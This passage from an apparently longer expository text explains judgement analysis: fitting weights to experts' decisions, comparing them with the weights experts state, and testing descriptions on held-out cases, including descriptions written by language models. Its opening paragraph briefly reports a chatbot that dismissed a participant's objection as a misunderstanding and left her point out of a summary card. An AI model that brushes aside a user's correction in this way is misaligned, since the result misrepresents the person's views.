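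Finally, an interviewer can ask for a case that the summary gets wrong: "Can you remember a year when you did something this summary wouldn't have led me to expect?" The grower then thinks about her own experience instead of the wording, and she may recall an exception that nobody had asked about. None of these studies tested the question systematically. But the Christian participant volunteered such a case when she objected that the card would have ChatGPT encourage Muslims and Buddhists in their faiths. The chatbot should have added the condition to the card, but it treated her objection as a misunderstanding.

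## Clinical judges: testing a description against decisions

An expert can approve a summary of her views and still decide the next case in a way it would not predict. Psychologists have compared descriptions with decisions since about 1960, using a method called judgement analysis or policy capturing. An expert judges many cases, and a statistical procedure estimates how much each piece of information affected the judgements. The expert does not have to explain anything, so the rule inferred from her judgements does not depend on her skill with words.

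### Fitting weights to judgements

The researcher first chooses the cues, meaning the pieces of information the expert will see, and gives each a number. Suppose a doctor reads about 100 patients and rates how likely she would be to prescribe a drug to each. If the cues are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the researcher looks for weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that make this sum come as close as possible to her ratings:

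predicted rating = constant + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Linear regression finds the weights that give the smallest total squared error. After adjusting for the cues' different scales, the researcher can compare the weights. A large weight means that the doctor's ratings changed a lot when that cue changed.

A regression can't find a cue that nobody recorded. If a nurse reacts to a baby's colour but the data contain only temperature and heart rate, the regression will weight those two cues and leave colour out. Interviews like those with the neonatal nurses are therefore still useful for finding out what to record.

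### Models that beat the people they came from

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) applied the method to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The psychologists used an 11-step scale to distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones, in the terms of the time. The patients already had clear diagnoses, so Goldberg could check the ratings against them.

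He fitted 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. He then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on.

Goldberg's explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. They get bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. The model applies the same weights every time. On the other hand, it loses any real skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that one score matters only when another is high. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows how these two effects balance:

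psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

model's accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ*

- *Rₛ* is how closely the model reproduces the psychologist's ratings. It averaged 0.77.
- *Rₑ* is how closely the best possible weighted sum of the cues matches the diagnoses. It was 0.46.
- *G* is how closely the model's predictions agree with those of that best possible sum. It averaged 0.68.
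- *C* is how closely the remaining part of the psychologist's ratings agrees with the remaining part of the diagnoses, once the weighted sums have explained what they can. It averaged 0.08.

The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying this by 0.77 gives 0.24 for the psychologist, and the second half of the equation adds about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the observed 0.28 because the inputs are averages. So the psychologists had some skill that the models did not capture, but it added less accuracy than they lost by departing from their own weights.

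Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings also removed much of the inconsistency. The average rating correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

The 0.77 matters more than the 0.31 for describing an expert, because it measures how well the model matches the psychologist, while the 0.31 measures how well it matches the diagnoses. A model that outperforms an expert is useful, but it must differ from her somewhere, as GPT-4o's replies to maths pupils differed from the teachers'. A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in a psychologist's ratings unexplained. Some of that is inconsistency and some may be tacit knowledge, but only repeated ratings of the same profiles could show how much is due to each.

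### What experts say they weigh

Researchers can also ask experts for their weights, typically by having them divide 100 points among the cues, and compare the answers with the fitted weights. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman studied 13 stockbrokers in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972). Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), report that the brokers' stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34. The brokers also disagreed so widely that each of the eight cues was the most important one according to at least one of them.

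People tend to say they use more cues than their judgements show. They overstate the weight they give to minor cues and understate the weight they give to the few that matter most. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) cites a study in which 98% of people said they had used all four available cues, but only 26% had.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues found the same pattern among family doctors in and around Plymouth. The doctors read 13 cues about each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and indicated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards they rated how much each cue had affected their decisions. The table shows how many doctors said that a cue made them more likely to prescribe, and how many had a statistically significant fitted weight in that direction.

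| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Ratings showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but less reliable when they said they had used one. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that these risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once.

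That is plausible, but the table probably exaggerates the gap. A regression on 130 cases can miss a cue that has a small effect. If the 13 cues together explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight below about 0.13 would usually not be statistically significant. The average weight for family history was 0.06, so many doctors may have used it as they said but misjudged how much it affected their ratings.

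The way researchers ask may also make experts seem to understand their own judgements less well than they do. Newell and Shanks point out that experts state their weights once, after a hundred or more judgements, while the fitted weights draw on every case. A doctor asked "How important is family history?" may also answer about heart disease instead of her own prescribing. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which people learning a prediction task rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction. These ratings agreed closely with the fitted weights, and giving them did not affect the accuracy of the predictions. The participants were novices, but an AI interviewer could easily ask experts for ratings after each case.

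### Two mornings in the orchard

When a stated rule and a fitted rule differ, a new case can show which describes the expert's decisions better. Suppose the pear grower scores three things from 0 to 10 each morning: how soft the fruit is, how hot the forecast is and how dark the seeds are. Higher scores favour picking. She says she gives softness a weight of 0.5, the forecast 0.3 and seed colour 0.2. A regression on her past decisions gives weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

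The researcher has held back two mornings. On morning X, the fruit was soft but the forecast was cool, and the scores were 8, 2 and 5. On morning Y, the fruit was hard and the forecast was hot, and the scores were 3, 8 and 4.

| | Morning X (8, 2, 5) | Morning Y (3, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.6 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.7 |
| Fitted weights | 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.6 |

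Her stated rule predicts that she would rather start picking on morning X, while the fitted rule predicts morning Y. The researcher describes both mornings to her, without mentioning either rule, and asks which she would rather start on. If she chooses Y, the fitted rule has described her better.

Most pairs of mornings would be useless for this purpose. If one morning had softer fruit, a hotter forecast and darker seeds than the other, both rules would rank it higher, and her choice would not show which rule described her better. A description can therefore predict a high proportion of an expert's decisions just because most cases are easy. The researcher should look for cases where the descriptions predict different decisions.

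This pair also slightly favours the fitted rule. The fitted scores are 3.1 apart, but the stated scores are only 0.9 apart, so if she chose Y, a defender of her stated rule could call it a close decision. A fairer pair would be (9, 2, 5) and (2, 7, 4). Her stated weights give these mornings 6.1 and 3.9, and the fitted weights give them 3.7 and 5.7, so the two rules firmly predict opposite choices. Even then, one choice could be a slip, and it would take a few dozen pairs to be reasonably sure.

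### Recognising one's own rule

Someone who can't accurately state how much weight she gives each factor in a judgment may still recognise those weights. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this in 1989 with students who judged job offers. They tested it again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) with students who judged possible room-mates.

Harries summarises the designs. In the first study, 40 students judged 115 jobs described by 19 cues. The weights they said they gave the cues correlated with the weights fitted to their judgments at 0.20 if they stated them before judging and 0.44 if they stated them afterwards. In the second, 77 students judged 100 room-mates described by 6 or 12 cues. The cues were almost uncorrelated for some students and correlated as they are in real life for others.

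Agreement between stated and fitted weights in the second study ranged from 0.43 to 0.92 and was higher with realistic cues. Harries describes these figures as correlations in one place and as transformed correlations in another. If they are transformed, the actual correlations range from about 0.41 to 0.73.

The researchers had fitted the weights to 70 of the 100 room-mates and kept 30 back. According to Newell and Shanks, the fitted weights predicted held-out judgements better than the weights the students stated, for almost every student in both studies. Yet when students saw an array of rules fitted to different people, they picked out their own much more often than chance. Reilly and Doherty called this an "astonishing degree of insight".

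Harries repeated the test with 32 of the Plymouth doctors, about ten months after they judged the imaginary patients. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of which was their own, and chose the three most likely to be theirs. Random choice would include the right chart 25% of the time. For the cholesterol drug, 17 of 30 doctors (57%) included their own chart. For drugs to prevent migraine, 12 of 30 (40%) did. They did about as well with charts of the weights they had stated themselves, including their own 60% of the time for the cholesterol drug and 40% for the migraine drugs.

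Harries doubts that this reveals any hidden self-knowledge. The doctors who recognised their fitted rules had not described them significantly better than the others had. A doctor may look for the chart closest to what she believes about herself. If she knows she is unusually strict with smokers, she can find her chart among 12 without knowing her other weights. Harries also suggests that doctors may choose the chart that looks most like textbook practice, which would favour those whose rules were conventional.

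How often doctors recognise their own rules also depends on how similar the alternatives are. Doctors agreed with one another more about migraine than about cholesterol, so the migraine charts looked more alike. This may be why they recognised their migraine rules less often, even though they had described them slightly better than their cholesterol rules.

Still, a recognition test is a useful addition to member checking, because choice blindness makes an expert's approval of a single summary weak evidence. If she instead has to pick her own summary from a set of six, where the other five describe colleagues, she can get it wrong, and a guess would be right only one time in six. The summaries should cover the same cues in the same style and at the same length, or she may identify hers by its wording.

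The researcher could also show the grower her stated rule and her fitted rule side by side and ask which one she follows. Choosing the stated rule would show what she believes about herself, and her ranking of the held-out mornings would show whether she was right. If she chose the fitted rule, the researcher should ask why before telling her where it came from. She may remember a hot week when she picked early, which would be new evidence, or she may just find the rule plausible.

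### When several rules fit the same choices

Fitted weights can look more precise than they are. In a real orchard, fruit may soften fastest in hot spells. If softness and heat always had the same score, weights of 0.2 and 0.7 would give the same predictions as weights of 0.7 and 0.2, because only their total would matter. Cues are seldom so closely related, but the more closely they are related, the harder it is to tell from the data how to divide the weight between them.

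Researchers often avoid this by inventing cases in which the cues are unrelated. Evans and colleagues kept every correlation between cues below 0.20. But an expert may treat invented cases differently. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who uses either excess weight or blood pressure as a sign of the same problem, because real patients tend to have both. She may switch between the two cues when imaginary patients have only one. The regression will then give each cue a moderate weight, and she will seem to lack insight because she calls both very important. The held-out cases should therefore include some real ones.

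Even when the cues are unrelated to each other, the weights may be wrong, because quite different weights can predict well. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that weighted sums outperform clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome even when all the weights are equal or come from intuition. Harries cites a study in which, for 49 of 89 people, equal weights reproduced the person's judgements better than the weights that person had stated. If equal weights predict nearly as well as the fitted ones, a high score is little evidence of which cue matters most to the expert.

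The rule may also have a form other than a weighted sum. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors. Both showed substantial configural judgement, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A weighted sum can imitate such a rule surprisingly well. Goldberg describes an experiment in which people learned to respond to size, shape and colour. The correct answers depended on how these cues combined, so the true rule was not a weighted sum. After training, one person's answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.84, and a weighted sum fitted to those answers reached 0.89.

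The stocking experiment has the same ambiguity. Newell and Shanks suggest that the shoppers, who favoured the right-most of the identical pairs, examined the stockings from left to right and kept switching to the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. This rule and "choose the pair on the right" predict the same choice. A held-out case in which shoppers started from the right could separate them, because the first rule would lead to the left-most pair and the second to the right-most. If the shoppers followed the first rule, they were telling the truth when they said they had judged quality.

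### What the weights leave out

A rule that predicts an expert's judgements doesn't show how the expert reasons, even when its weights are accurate. Researchers call such a rule "paramorphic", meaning that it matches the overall pattern of the judgements without describing the thinking behind them. Goldberg himself said it was probably inappropriate to use these models to explain how clinicians combine cues.

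Eleven of the Plymouth doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe the cholesterol-lowering drug to smokers. Asked for reasons, some doctors said that lowering cholesterol was a waste of money when smoking was the greater danger. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit, and others asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. All three reasons produce the same negative weight for smoking, but they lead to different decisions in new situations. If a patient promised to quit once they got the drug, a doctor who was withholding it to make patients quit might agree, while one who thought it was wasted on smokers would have no reason to.

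Stated reasons can therefore contain information that the fitted weights lack, and a good interview can even produce a rule that predicts judgements better than the weights do. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Ikomi and Guion that used structured interviews to learn how flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the rule from the interview predicted judgements more accurately than the fitted weights. The group was small, but the result suggests that stated rules perform poorly partly because experts are asked to divide up points.

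### Testing a language model's description

A language model can combine the two approaches. It can read the grower's interview and her past decisions, then write that she "picks early when the forecast is hot, except from the old trees by the road". A simple weighted sum cannot express such an exception. To test the description, as with fitted weights, someone who has never met the grower, or another language model, uses it to predict her decisions in held-out cases.

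Holding back some cases for testing matters more as descriptions become more flexible, because a flexible description can fit accidents in the data. Even Goldberg's 11-weight models did this. At one hospital or clinic with 200 patients, all 29 models diagnosed more accurately than the psychologists they were modelling when Goldberg tested them on the same patients he had used to fit them. When he fitted the models to 33 patients and tested them on the other 167, the models were more accurate in 62% of the comparisons. A language model that has read twelve seasons of harvest records could add an exception that explains one odd year and never applies again.

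A score on held-out cases also needs to be compared with two baselines. The model may know enough about pears to guess the grower's decisions, so its predictions should be better with the description than without it. Strong models did no better with the delivery company's auditing rules than without them. The predictions should also be better than those made from another grower's description. If they aren't, the description may be a fair account of how growers decide, but it doesn't capture anything particular to this one.

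A description's accuracy should also be compared with the grower's own consistency, because no description can predict all her choices if she would not make the same ones twice. Goldberg reported that for many clinical decisions, a weighted sum already predicted a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed. If a language model's description predicts 85% of the grower's choices, the researcher should therefore check how often the grower makes the same choice when given the same case again.

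Suppose she ranks the same pairs of mornings twice, a month apart, and gives the same answer 82% of the time. A description of how she chooses might still match her answers more often than that. If she makes her usual choice on each pair 90% of the time, her two answers agree when both are usual (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are slips (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which adds up to 82%. A description of her usual choices would then be right 90% of the time, more often than her own earlier answers, because those contain slips too. If instead she is certain about most pairs and chooses at random on the rest, no description could do better than 82%.

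If a clinician's consistency on repeated cases is 82%, a description that scored 85% could be close to the best possible, but dividing 85 by 82 and reporting 104% would be misleading. Reporting both percentages and the number of repeated cases is clearer. With 40 repeats, the estimate of her consistency would be accurate only to within about 12 percentage points.
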